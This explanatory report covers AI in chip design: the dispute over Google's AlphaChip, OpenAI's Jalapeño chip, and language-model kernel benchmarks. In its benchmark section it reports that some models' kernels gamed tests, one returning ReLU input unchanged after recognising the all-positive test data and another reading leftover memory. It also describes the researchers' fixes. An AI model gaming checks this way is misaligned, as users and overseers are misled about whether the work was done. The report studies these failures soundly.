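AI has a longer public record in layout than in any other part of chip design, and its use there has also been debated the longest. Engineers divide a chip into dozens of blocks. Each block can contain hundreds of macros, which are large components such as memories, and millions of standard cells, which are tiny logic circuits. Macro placement means choosing positions for the macros so that the cells and wires fit well around them. Poor positions lengthen the wires, which wastes power and delays signals.

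Google began using reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, for this task in 2020, and later named its system AlphaChip. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, describe the procedure:

1. Software groups the millions of standard cells into a few thousand clusters and divides the block's area into a grid, typically about 30 squares by 30.
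2. A neural network places the macros one at a time, starting with the largest. It can choose only squares that still have enough room.
3. When all the macros are in place, a simpler program positions the clusters. It treats wires as springs that pull connected parts together, and pushes overlapping parts away from each other.
4. The system calculates a reward for the complete layout and adjusts the network so that good choices become more likely. It then starts again from an empty grid.

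The network receives no reward until the last macro is in place. The reward is then:

reward = −wire length − λ × congestion − γ × density

Congestion measures how crowded the wiring is, and density measures how tightly the parts are packed. Their weights, λ and γ, were both 0.01 in the 2021 experiments. The system estimates the length of a connection by adding the width and height of the smallest rectangle around the connected points. For points at (0, 0), (4, 1) and (2, 3), the estimate is 4 + 3 = 7.

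This reward is a proxy for what engineers want, which is a fast chip that uses little power. Design tools can calculate those properties, but they may take up to 72 hours per layout, and the network needs tens of thousands of examples. At 72 hours each, 10,000 evaluations in a row would take 82 years. The proxy takes a fraction of a second to calculate but leaves out timing, meaning whether signals arrive when the circuit needs them.

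Google first pre-trained the network for 48 hours on 20 blocks from its TPUs, the company's own AI chips. This pre-training is meant to help the network lay out new blocks, as experience helps an engineer. Google then trained the network for up to six more hours on each new block. On one open-source processor, the pre-trained network reached a good layout more than 30 hours sooner than one without pre-training.

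### The 2021 results

Mirhoseini and colleagues compared AlphaChip with Google's human engineers on five TPU blocks that AlphaChip had not seen. A commercial tool added the standard cells and measured the result. The first two columns show how much AlphaChip's layout differed from the engineers' layout. The last two show the most by which any signal missed its deadline, in trillionths of a second.

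| Block | Power | Wire length | Longest delay, engineers | Longest delay, AlphaChip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4% | +0.3% | 136 | 84 |
| 2 | −12% | −6% | 75 | 59 |
| 3 | −3% | +0.3% | 18 | 11 |
| 4 | +2% | −2% | 58 | 52 |
| 5 | +2% | −4% | 107 | 68 |

AlphaChip's layouts used about 3% less power on average and 2% less wire than the engineers' layouts. Its main advantage was speed. It took less than six hours per block, while the engineers had refined their layouts over several months. RePlAce, an academic program that was also tested, finished in under an hour, but three of its five layouts failed to meet timing or congestion limits.

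### The dispute over AlphaChip

Critics argued that Google had compared AlphaChip with weak alternatives. In *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, Markov (2024) objects that Google's six-hour figure excludes pre-training, that five secret blocks are too few, and that Google ran RePlAce on clustered cells, though it wasn't designed for them. He also argues that AlphaChip's reward can't account for improvements in timing because it doesn't include timing, and that these improvements vary a lot from run to run.

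Markov prefers simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s. It starts with a complete layout and repeatedly moves or swaps macros. At first it accepts some changes that make the layout worse, so that it doesn't get stuck, but it accepts fewer of them over time. Google's 2021 experiments included a version of this method, but Markov considers that version poor. His article relies mainly on two studies, one by a second team at Google and one by researchers at the University of California, San Diego, in which better versions beat AlphaChip.

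Google's researchers replied the same month in *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024). They point out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools, and that he did not say in his article that he had co-authored the unpublished Google study. They say that an internal committee at Google found that the data did not support the study's conclusions.

Goldie and colleagues objected to the San Diego study mainly on technical grounds. They said the researchers had not pre-trained AlphaChip, which they compared to judging a Go program that has never seen a game of Go. They also said the researchers had used half as many graphics processors as Google and a twentieth as many programs for collecting experience, and had stopped training too early. The study tested AlphaChip on 45- and 12-nanometre designs, whereas Google uses it for processes of 7 nanometres and below.

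The San Diego team then repeated its tests to answer these objections. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025) describes the new tests, which used the pre-trained network that Google released in August 2024. The team used ten times as many collecting programs as before, doubled the recommended training, added 7-nanometre designs, and took every layout through the full commercial design flow. The table shows the results for BlackParrot, a processor with 220 macros, in a 7-nanometre process.

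| Method | Wire length (metres) | Longest delay (trillionths of a second) | Running time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 8.9 | 201 | 58 |
| Simulated annealing | 7.3 | 120 | 10 |
| RePlAce, newer version | 6.7 | 96 | 0.2 |
| Cadence's commercial tool | 6.1 | 111 | 0.7 |
| Human experts | 6.5 | 89 | Under 12 |

AlphaChip did worst on all three measures here, but not in every test. Across nine combinations of design and process, simulated annealing produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven and a better proxy score in six. AlphaChip had smaller total delays in most. Cadence's tool produced the shortest wires in eight of the nine. For the 45-nanometre version of BlackParrot, Cadence's tool needed about 2.6 processor-hours, compared with 21,500 for AlphaChip.

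Cheng and colleagues also found that the proxy predicts the final result poorly. They ranked 30 good layouts by proxy score and by each property of the finished design. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the agreement was 0.40 for wire length, 0.32 for power and 0.05 for the longest delay. Goldie and colleagues had answered a similar finding from the first study by noting that machine learning often succeeds with weak proxies, such as next-word prediction in training language models.

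Pre-training helped less than Google had reported. On three versions of a smaller processor, the pre-trained network took about as long to reach a good layout as one trained from scratch. Pre-training did help on a design with 532 macros, where training from scratch failed. Simulated annealing still produced a better layout of that design in 10 hours than AlphaChip did in 189 hours.

### Used in TPUs, but better than what?

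Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in real chips. It taped out 10 in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium, the sixth TPU generation, according to Goldie and colleagues. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that MediaTek, a large chip company, has extended the method for its own products.

Google's use of AlphaChip's layouts in its TPUs shows that they were good enough to manufacture, but not that they were better than what the best alternative tool could have produced. The improvements Google DeepMind has published for the three TPU generations are relative to its own engineers, not to other software. Markov suggests that Google may have used AlphaChip on less critical blocks simply because it was an in-house product. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd for a project worth billions of dollars, and say that the TPU team took a long time to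 trust the layouts.

In a Google comparison from May 2020, engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks without knowing which method had produced them. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool on 13 blocks and lost on 4, and beat another on 15 and lost on 1, with ties on the rest. Outsiders can't check these results because the tool vendors' licences prohibit publishing the details.

Both sides could be right about their own tests. Google's internal version may work well on TPU blocks, which resemble the blocks it was trained on, while the released version does poorly on other designs. Commercial tools may also have improved since the 2020 comparison. But on public evidence, AlphaChip is not the best available method. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published outside reproduction of the 2021 results. *Nature* attached a warning to the 2021 paper in 2023, then removed it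 a year later and published an addendum by the authors.

*How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) proposes learning the reward for chip placement from layouts by human experts. It notes that AlphaChip learns slowly because its reward comes only at the end of placement, and that good placement also depends on factors such as power delivery.

The effect of AI chip design on the pace of AI progress depends on how much it improves on the tools that engineers would otherwise have used. The difference was small in the nine San Diego tests, where layouts from Cadence's tool used between 2% more and 8% less power than AlphaChip's. Better macro placement therefore offers a modest one-off improvement. Faster placement could matter more if it lets engineers try many architectures, since testing how well a single one could be laid out could previously take months.

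### How much a faster stage shortens a project

Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to predict the benefit of speeding up part of a program, also applies to a design schedule. If a stage takes up a share p of the project and becomes s times faster, then:

speed-up of the whole project = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

As an illustration, suppose a project takes 20 months and its stages don't overlap. Architecture takes 3 months, writing RTL takes 3, verification takes 8, and layout and sign-off take 6.

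| What becomes ten times faster | New duration (months) | Speed-up of the whole project |
|---|---|---|
| Writing RTL | 17.3 | 1.16 |
| Layout and sign-off | 14.6 | 1.37 |
| Verification | 12.8 | 1.56 |
| Writing RTL and verification | 10.1 | 1.98 |
| Everything except layout and sign-off | 7.4 | 2.70 |

Even if AI wrote the RTL instantly, the project would still take 17 months. Amdahl's law also explains how Synopsys can claim both a 50-fold and a twofold gain. If a task that takes up half the schedule is done 50 times faster, the whole project is done 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.01) = 1.96 times faster.

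Verification and sign-off are likely to limit how fast agents can design chips, because much of that work is running other software. A Cadence executive told Tom's Hardware, for its survey of design agents, that a single tool can run for days or weeks in the later stages. An agent that instantly decides what to try next still has to wait for the tool to finish. More computers can run several attempts at once, but they don't shorten a series of attempts in which each depends on the last result.

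Faster design can also create more to verify. If AI produces ten candidate circuits where engineers used to produce one, a person or a tool must verify that the chosen one is correct. ArchAgent's data-losing policy shows why engineers can't rely on a high score alone. Software companies can correct an error after release, but an error in a finished chip may require a new tape-out. Synopsys therefore expects people to keep control of crucial approvals.

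In real projects, stages overlap and repeat. If verification starts while engineers are still writing RTL, speeding up the writing may save less time than the table suggests. But when a layout fails its timing checks, engineers may have to change the RTL and verify it again, so a better first design can save time in several stages. A company may also spend the time it saves on trying more designs instead of finishing sooner. AI would then improve each generation of chips without making new generations come out more often. Either way, manufacturing the chips still takes months.

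## OpenAI's Jalapeño as a case of a chip designed with AI

Jalapeño is a better test of AI-assisted design than the systems described so far, because language models worked on a large AI chip that a factory then made. Redwood never reached tape-out, and AlphaChip handles only part of the layout. But OpenAI supplied most of the figures about Jalapeño, and nobody designed the same chip without AI for comparison.

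### From first hires to working chips

SemiAnalysis, a research firm whose staff visited OpenAI's laboratory, reports in *OpenAI Jalapeño* (2026) that OpenAI began work on the chip in mid-2024, when it hired the first members of the team. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) summarises the timeline that OpenAI showed at Hot Chips, an annual chip conference. The timeline below adds dates from other accounts.

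| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI hires the first team members and starts design work |
| Late 2024 | The team settles on an architecture concept |
| About February 2025 | Engineers write the first RTL (counting back nine months from tape-out) |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| May 2026 | The first chips come back from the factory |
| June 2026 | OpenAI and Broadcom announce the chip |
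| August 2026 | OpenAI presents performance results at Hot Chips |
| End of 2026 | Planned start of deployment |
| 2027 | Planned growth in production |

As of early December 2026, OpenAI had not announced that it had begun deploying Jalapeño. In August it expected a limited number of systems in 2026 and more in 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). SemiAnalysis expects most of the 2027 output to come late that year. The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips in SB Energy Data Center* reports that OpenAI was in talks to install about 300 megawatts of the chips at one site. A rack of 128 chips and its host computers together draw about 160 kilowatts, so 300 megawatts would power at most about 240,000 chips.

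The design also changed after the November tape-out. By August a revised version, or stepping, was in the factory, and it delivers up to 25% more performance per watt than the first. Tom's Hardware considers this closer to the gain expected from a new generation than from a stepping, and suggests that the new team may have overlooked problems in the original design. By then the second generation was approaching tape-out, and OpenAI had started on a third.

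### What the nine months measure

Lorica (2026), interviewing Ho in *Inside OpenAI's First Chip*, mentions hearing that Jalapeño took nine, 16 or 19 months to develop. These periods fit a single timeline but start and end at different points.

| Start | End | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| First RTL | Tape-out | 9 months |
| First hires | Tape-out | About 16 months |
| Architecture concept | First chip | Under 20 months |

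OpenAI's June announcement also describes the nine months as running "from design to production", but mass production had not started when they ended.

Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, told Tom's Hardware that the old baseline for developing a chip was roughly 18 months to two years. He did not say when that period starts. If it runs from first RTL to tape-out, Jalapeño took at most half the usual time, saving 9 to 15 months. If it starts with the first hires, Jalapeño took 16 months, saving 2 to 8 months.

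A ninefold or tenfold gain in writing RTL would not be enough to produce the larger saving. If physical layout and sign-off took six months both before and after, and no stages overlapped, the remaining work would have had to go four to six times as fast, shrinking from 12–18 months to three. That work includes verification as well as RTL. In practice the stages did overlap. OpenAI's engineers made major changes up to the day they froze the RTL, and they developed the specification as they tested designs instead of completing it first.

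Ho told Tom's Hardware that he doubts OpenAI will run nine-month projects back to back, because the underlying technologies will not be ready and a chip that is 2% better does not justify replacing a fleet. He also would not promise nine months for a more complex chip, though he expects AI to shorten any project. A shorter schedule lets a company start later and use newer information about its models, but hardware progress speeds up only if the company also completes more generations or improves each one more.

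### What AI did and what people did

OpenAI's team averaged fewer than 100 people. According to the Argentine news site Infobae, the team designed the overall system, including the accelerator, the memory hierarchy and the network between chips, while Broadcom did most of the physical design and worked on manufacturing.

The models mainly helped with the early stages of design. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) credits them with exploring different implementations, shortening the cycle of design, measurement and verification, and optimising arithmetic circuits. Engineers could propose a change, test it on simulated AI workloads, and see its effect on speed and chip area sooner than before.

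Much of this work used XLS, an open-source tool that originated at Google. Engineers describe a circuit in a language close to ordinary programming, and XLS converts it into Verilog, a standard language for RTL. According to Xataka's *Diseñar un chip de IA suele llevar años* (2026), OpenAI engineer Chris Leary said that AI was much better at work that looked like software, and that XLS benefited from this.

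AI contributed less to routing, layout and other late stages, which OpenAI left largely to Broadcom and its existing methods. The team used standard commercial tools for sign-off because Ho saw no real alternative. After the first chips arrived, OpenAI used its models to write kernels for them.

The models improved during the project. OpenAI started with o3-mini, a small reasoning model, in early 2025 and says that even this model found worthwhile circuit improvements. Infobae reports that by the end, engineers were using precursors of GPT-6 Astra that could write Verilog directly and came close to operating some design tools on their own. OpenAI has not disclosed which model did which task, so outsiders can't tell how much each improvement in the models helped. The project is also weak evidence of the limits of the models available a year after tape-out.

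### From a smaller circuit to a smaller chip

OpenAI has published gains for individual circuits and for the larger units that contain many of them. At Hot Chips, it reported a 56% improvement over a human baseline for a circuit that multiplies 16-bit numbers. The figure covers power, performance and area, but ServeTheHome does not specify how much each changed. OpenAI also reports that a separate adder takes up 15% less area with no change in the number of clock cycles.

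The gains for whole units are smaller. At Hot Chips, OpenAI reported a 10% reduction in area for the matrix unit and 8% for the vector unit, which applies simpler operations to many numbers at once. In November, OpenAI raised the vector figure to about 13% and left the matrix figure at 10%. The November figures count only the area of standard cells, which may explain why the vector figure changed.

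The saving for the whole chip is smaller again, because a chip also contains memories, control circuits and connections to other chips. Hardwareluxx's *KI optimiert KI-Chips* makes the same point about OpenAI's figures. For a chip in which each unit i takes up a share pᵢ of the area and shrinks by a fraction sᵢ:

saving on the whole chip = p₁ × s₁ + p₂ × s₂ + …

Suppose the matrix units take up 30% of Jalapeño's main die and the vector units 10%. These shares are only illustrative.

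| Part of the die | Share of area | Saving within that part | Saving on the whole die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix units | 30% | 10% | 3.0% |
| Vector units | 10% | 8% | 0.8% |
| Everything else | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 3.8% |

With the newer vector figure of 13%, the total would be 4.3%. The cost of a finished system falls by an even smaller percentage because its memory, packaging and networking still cost the same.

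Designers can instead fill the saved space with more arithmetic circuits, and OpenAI says the savings let it fit more computing performance into the chip. If each matrix unit is 10% smaller, 1 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11 times as many fit in the same space, which could raise peak matrix speed by up to 11%. Chip price-performance has recently grown 49% a year, so an 11% gain equals about three months of progress if cost does not change. Real workloads would gain less, because text generation by a language model is usually limited by how fast data arrives from memory rather than by arithmetic speed.

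The size of the gain also depends on how good the human baseline was. SemiAnalysis says the comparison was with the initial versions of the blocks, whereas Infobae describes a design that people had already optimised. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said its models improved components "that humans have already optimized" and found changes that would have taken designers weeks to identify, according to Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations that would've taken humans weeks*. By his account, people could have found these changes too, so the benefit of AI was having them ready before tape-out.

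### Performance against Nvidia's chips

OpenAI compared Jalapeño with two Nvidia Blackwell chips, the GB200 and the GB300, on InferenceX, a public benchmark run by SemiAnalysis. In these tests, each request had a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and an answer of about 1,000. The table shows the most tokens each chip processed per second per kilowatt and the shortest time it took to complete a request.

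| AI model | Nvidia chip | Tokens per second per kW, Jalapeño | Tokens per second per kW, Nvidia | Ratio | Seconds per request, Jalapeño | Seconds per request, Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 | 44,960 | 1.9 | 1.03 | 1.80 |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 19,641 | 11,781 | 1.7 | 1.65 | 5.99 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 18,195 | 11,862 | 1.5 | 1.56 | 5.31 |

Jalapeño's lead narrows when Nvidia's GB300 uses multi-token prediction, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. Jalapeño, which did not use it, was then 1.5 times as efficient as the GB300 on DeepSeek R1 and finished a request 2.2 times as fast.

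For DeepSeek R1, OpenAI also reports a much larger advantage, 104-fold, when the chips are compared at the fastest speed per user that the GB300 could reach. A chip running at its top speed per user serves very few users at once and so uses its power inefficiently, which makes this ratio a poor estimate of the general gain.

These figures divide each chip's output by its rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. Multiplying by those ratings gives about 16,500 tokens per second for a GB300 on DeepSeek R1 and about 13,700 for a Jalapeño, so Jalapeño's lead in efficiency on that model comes entirely from its lower power rating. OpenAI measured sustained power of no more than 550 watts for its own chip but published no such measurement for Nvidia's, so the true efficiency ratio could be higher or lower.

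A chip's power rating also leaves out much of the power a data centre needs. In Jalapeño's rack, 128 chips at 700 watts account for about 90 of the rack's 160 kilowatts. SemiAnalysis compared the systems by total power use and still found Jalapeño ahead of Blackwell in almost all cases. It watched OpenAI's benchmark runs in person, but OpenAI provided all the numbers. SemiAnalysis also notes that OpenAI had not published results for long, multi-step agent tasks, which put more strain on the software that manages memory and requests.

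Blackwell is also an older generation. Jalapeño and Nvidia's Rubin both use a newer type of memory and a newer manufacturing process, and Rubin taped out one month before Jalapeño. SemiAnalysis considers Rubin the fairer comparison. It found that Jalapeño produced more output per megawatt than Rubin had in early tests, while their costs per token were almost equal. Some of Jalapeño's cost advantage comes from OpenAI paying Broadcom's profit margin instead of Nvidia's higher one. Rubin systems were already starting to reach customers, whereas OpenAI had only engineering samples.

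The comparison with Rubin also suggests where Jalapeño's efficiency comes from. The two chips' main dies are similar in size and use the same process, but in 4-bit arithmetic a Rubin die peaks at 17.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and Jalapeño's at 13.4 × 10¹⁵. Smaller arithmetic circuits therefore did not give Jalapeño more peak speed for its area. SemiAnalysis attributes much of Jalapeño's performance to simpler memory and networking. Each group of cores has fast access to its own part of the memory, so data travels less and the arithmetic units wait less. The published accounts credit these architectural choices to OpenAI's engineers.

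Jalapeño is also not designed for training. Its results show that a specialised chip can run models efficiently, but they don't measure how much AI-assisted design could lower the cost of a training run.

### Other explanations for the speed

In its June announcement, OpenAI gives three reasons for the fast schedule: close cooperation between its hardware and software teams, Broadcom's expertise in turning designs into silicon, and its own AI models. It does not estimate how much each contributed to the total time saved, whether that was nine months or some other amount.

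The team was small and experienced. Ho and other leading engineers had worked on Google's TPUs. An early plan also suggests that the schedule did not depend entirely on what AI later contributed. In late 2024, Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI reportedly builds custom AI chips as it embraces AMD* cited a Reuters report that OpenAI had about 20 chip engineers and aimed to release a chip by 2026. TechRadar's *Nvidia, look away! OpenAI is almost ready to deliver first prototype* reported that by early 2025 the team had grown to 40 and planned to send the design to TSMC that year. OpenAI set this target before its models had done much of the design, and met it with the November tape-out. This evidence is only suggestive, because the planners may have counted on help from AI, and chip projects without such help often miss their targets.

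Starting from scratch could have helped or hindered the team. Ho presents it as a handicap because older projects can reuse existing circuits, but SemiAnalysis points out that OpenAI's engineers also did not have to support old software or earlier designs. The engineers further simplified the project by avoiding risky technologies such as 3D chip stacking and optical connections built into the package.

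XLS could have saved time without language models, because engineers can usually change a short, high-level description faster than detailed RTL. XLS also resembles software, which made the models more useful. If a team without AI would have gained two months from XLS, and a team with AI gained five, the extra three months come from using XLS and AI together. As with hardware and software in the Shapley calculations, any split of those three months between the two is a convention.

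But money and an experienced partner do not guarantee success. SemiAnalysis notes that Meta and Microsoft had worked on AI chips for much longer without getting their programmes off the ground, and it takes Jalapeño's schedule as evidence that AI accelerates chip design. The comparison makes AI a plausible cause of the faster schedule, but it can't separate AI's effect from that of differences in teams, partners and goals. According to Xataka, Ho told an interviewer that OpenAI was not claiming that anyone could build a leading AI chip with Codex alone.

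### What a fair test would need

The most direct test would give two equally experienced teams the same specification, manufacturing process, commercial tools and physical-design partner, but let only one team use language models. Both teams would work until their designs passed the same checks on function, timing and power. Researchers would then compare the elapsed time, engineers' hours, computing cost and number of errors found later. Because even equally experienced teams differ in skill, the test would need several pairs, which would be very expensive for a chip of Jalapeño's size.

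A company could run a cheaper test inside one project by randomly assigning some circuit blocks to engineers with AI and the rest to engineers without it, giving each group the same time, and comparing the results after physical layout. This would measure the gain in circuit quality fairly well. It would miss effects on the overall schedule, because a block that finishes early saves no time if the project is waiting for another one.

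OpenAI's work with AMD comes closer to a fair test than Jalapeño does, because AMD's engineers had already heavily optimised the circuits. But the figure of up to 14% is the best result, not the average, and the work had no comparison group of AMD engineers who spent the same five months trying to improve the same circuits without the models.

OpenAI has run a more controlled experiment on two small open-source processor cores, PicoRV32 and Ibex. It asked five models either to speed up the existing code or to design a core from written requirements, with the same budget of about 112,000 tokens per run, and scored the results on programs the models had not seen. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average score when improving existing code. All five models scored higher when they started from requirements, perhaps partly because they could leave out features the tests did not reward. A new team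 designing a chip from scratch has some of the same freedom. The experiment did not include human engineers for comparison, and it estimated clock speed before physical layout.

Jalapeño's second generation could provide better evidence than the first of whether AI speeds up chip design. The team and partner will be much the same, and OpenAI intends to use AI in more of the verification and physical design. If those stages speed up more than the ones where AI already helped, AI will be a more likely cause than general experience. The second project will also start with existing code and a tested architecture, so a shorter schedule alone would not show that AI was the cause.

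## AI-written kernels and other gains from existing chips

Kernels, unlike circuit designs, can raise the output of chips already in use, often within days of being written. AI systems have become good at writing kernels, so these gains can arrive well before those from chip design. They are limited, however, because no kernel can make a chip run faster than its peak speed.

### How engineers make a kernel fast

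A chip's arithmetic units can process data much faster than its main memory can supply it. According to ServeTheHome, Jalapeño can perform 13.4 quadrillion operations per second in 4-bit arithmetic, while its memory delivers 15.4 trillion bytes per second. To run at full speed, the arithmetic units must do about 870 operations for every byte from memory, or 435 for every 4-bit number.

Tiling is the main way to do more operations on each number fetched from memory. When a kernel multiplies two matrices, each entry in the result combines a row of the first matrix with a column of the second. A simple kernel fetches that row and column from main memory again for every entry. A tiled kernel loads blocks of both matrices into the small, fast memory beside the arithmetic units and uses them to compute a square block of results. For n-by-n matrices and b-by-b blocks of results, this cuts the numbers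 fetched from 2n³ to 2n³/b. With b = 128, the kernel fetches 128 times less data for the same arithmetic.

Good kernels also fetch the next tile while the arithmetic units work on the current one. If fetching and calculating each take one microsecond per tile, overlapping them nearly halves the running time. Engineers can reduce memory traffic further by fusing several operations into one kernel, so that the result of a multiplication goes straight into the next step instead of being written to main memory and read back.

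These choices interact. Larger tiles reduce traffic, but they leave less room in a small memory for the second set of tiles that overlapping requires. The best combination depends on the chip and the matrix sizes, so engineers find it largely by trial and error.

AI systems can run those trials quickly. A typical kernel finishes in milliseconds, and a program can check its output against that of a slow but trusted version. An agent can test hundreds of kernels in the time ArchAgent needed for a single long processor simulation. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve, the system behind ArchAgent, organises such a search. An engineer supplies instructions, a working program and an evaluator that scores new versions. Only the best correct programs become starting points for the next round of rewriting. The system also keeps some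 variety among those programs, such as in length, so the search doesn't settle on one approach too early.

### Benchmark scores and their baselines

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gave language models 250 tasks written in PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building neural networks. The models had to replace the PyTorch code with a faster kernel that produced the same output. The benchmark's measure, fast_p, is the percentage of kernels that are correct and more than p times as fast as the original. The best models of early 2025 matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than 20% of the tasks.

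*Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), from the evaluation nonprofit METR, showed in the same month that those models could do much better with more attempts. METR removed 45 flawed tasks from KernelBench and added 14 based on newer systems such as DeepSeek-V3. It then built an agent that made up to 300 attempts on most tasks and started new attempts from successful earlier ones. With this agent, the best kernels from three older models ran 1.81 times as fast as the PyTorch code on average, compared with 1.05 times for the best of the original KernelBench agents. The average rose to 2.01 times when METR took the best kernels from all the models it tested, including the newer o3-mini.

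Results were still improving after 200 to 300 attempts. On average, optimising a task with o3-mini paid for itself after the program had run for 27 hours on an H100. A human kernel engineer may cost thousands of dollars per kernel, so only a much larger project can recover the expense.

METR estimated that leading developers spend about five engineer-years making each model design run efficiently, roughly 100,000 times the resources its agent used. It did not conclude that AI could replace those engineers. The agent started from plain, untuned PyTorch code, every task ran on a single chip, and no human experts attempted the same tasks. The agent also failed to adapt FlashAttention-2, an expert-written attention kernel, to new constraints.

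Some of the fastest kernels on such benchmarks don't do the work. METR found one that requested a block of memory without filling it and happened to receive the block where the correct answer was still stored. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more deliberate case, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had to write a kernel for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. Its kernel recognised the shape of the test data and returned the input unchanged. It passed, with a reported speed-up of 374 times, because all the test inputs were positive.

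Zhang and colleagues made two changes to the benchmark. They ran each kernel on three more sets of inputs: the original numbers tripled, divided by 100, and with their signs reversed. They also switched on a PyTorch setting that sends matrix multiplications to the chip's matrix units in a slightly less precise number format. Most users can turn this setting on with one line of code, but the standard benchmark left it off, so a model could appear to beat PyTorch just by calling Nvidia's library with the setting on.

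With both changes, the average speed of GPT-5.5's kernels fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's to 0.88 times, which was still the best result among the seven models that Zhang and colleagues tested in May 2026. The table shows GPT-5.5's results on the benchmark's three levels.

| Tasks | Correct on at least one of five tries | Average speed relative to PyTorch | Share of tasks faster than PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
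| Single operations | 99% | 0.90 | 52% |
| Chains of operations | 99% | 0.85 | 65% |
| Whole models | 96% | 0.92 | 32% |

For chains of operations, nearly all of the fall came from the fairer baseline. For single operations, where shortcuts like the ReLU kernel are easier, the extra inputs lowered the average from 1.37 to 1.17 before the baseline changed. The original benchmark also ignored the extra memory that speed can require. Of GPT-5.5's correct kernels, 28% needed more memory than PyTorch did.

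METR's average of 2.01 and the newer 0.88 were measured differently, so the fall doesn't mean that models got worse. METR's agent was given each kernel's speed and could try again, whereas Zhang and colleagues collected five separate answers without giving feedback. METR also counted a failed task as a speed-up of 1, because an engineer can keep the old code, while the newer average includes kernels that were slower than PyTorch. METR's rule is closer to how a company would use AI-written kernels, and the newer baseline is closer to the code a company would start from. Applying METR's rule to the newer baseline would give an average above 1, since GPT-5.5's kernels were faster than PyTorch on about half the tasks.

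Models do worse when a task involves several chips. Together AI tested GPT-5.5 and other models on 87 problems from real code, in which a kernel must also move data between graphics processors. The best model solved fewer than a third of them, although a few of the kernels were faster than any public version. Large models always run on many chips, and communication between the chips can take up more than 20% of response time.

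### Kernels in use at Google and OpenAI

Company reports avoid some of the benchmarks' problems, because a kernel that runs in production has to work and is usually compared with code that experts have tuned. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in training Google's Gemini models. This made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also made a FlashAttention kernel up to 32.5% faster by changing low-level instructions that engineers normally leave to the compiler. The optimization work took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort.

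Besides improving kernels, AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning tasks to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide, according to Google Cloud. Google describes the recovery as continuous, meaning that the 0.7% stays available, not that it grows by another 0.7% each year. Chip price-performance has recently grown by 49% a year, so a gain of this size equals about six days of progress, though it applies to old machines as well as new ones.

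OpenAI has reported much larger gains on Jalapeño. In one test on the first chips, its models raised the performance of an attention kernel from 0.31% of the chip's theoretical limit to 88.94% in about 40 hours, according to Infobae. That is a 287-fold improvement, mostly because the starting kernel hardly used the chip. The time taken and the final performance are more informative, since the final performance leaves at most another 12% to gain.

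A comparison with expert code gives a better idea of what the models added. OpenAI reports that for some attention and mixture-of-experts blocks of GPT-OSS, an open model, AI-written versions ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as versions by its own experts. The models started from working kernels, and OpenAI checked the results on the chip. But the experts had worked with the new chip for at most three months, so their kernels were probably far less refined than the best ones for Nvidia's hardware. OpenAI also chose which blocks to report.

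The wider software effort also moved quickly. SemiAnalysis saw throughput more than double at some settings in less than two weeks, and within eight days the team moved a large model from groups of 8 chips to groups of 32. Some of the kernels are about 3,000 lines long, and OpenAI tests them with correctness checks and a tool that looks for programming errors. People supervised the early kernels closely, but later versions of Codex needed less help. OpenAI had no kernel for the type of attention that DeepSeek's models use until it prepared for the benchmark, when Codex wrote one without intervention from OpenAI's kernel engineers.

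Jalapeño's design makes some of this work harder for people. Its cores rely on prefetching, which avoids fixed delays but makes a kernel's speed hard to predict. TechInsights says OpenAI uses Codex to find kernels and prefetch patterns for each size of calculation. OpenAI could choose hardware with a higher possible speed partly because it expected AI to do the tedious tuning.

Richard Ho told Tom's Hardware that his team was shocked at how much Codex had improved between the November 2025 tape-out and the start of kernel work in May. He still credits skilled engineers with guiding it.

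### From one kernel to a whole training run

A faster kernel shortens only the part of a training run spent executing it. Amdahl's law applies as it does to design schedules, with p as the kernel's share of the run time and s as the kernel's speed-up.

AlphaEvolve sped up a Gemini training kernel by a factor of 1.23, which cut Gemini's whole training time by 1%. The faster kernel takes 1 ÷ 1.23 = 81.3% of its former time, saving 18.7%, so it must have taken up only about 1 ÷ 18.7 = 5.3% of training time before the speedup.

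| Kernel's share of run time | Whole-run speed-up if the kernel is 1.23× as fast | If it is 1.8× as fast | If it takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.05 |
| 30% | 1.06 | 1.15 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 1.13 | 1.36 | 2.50 |

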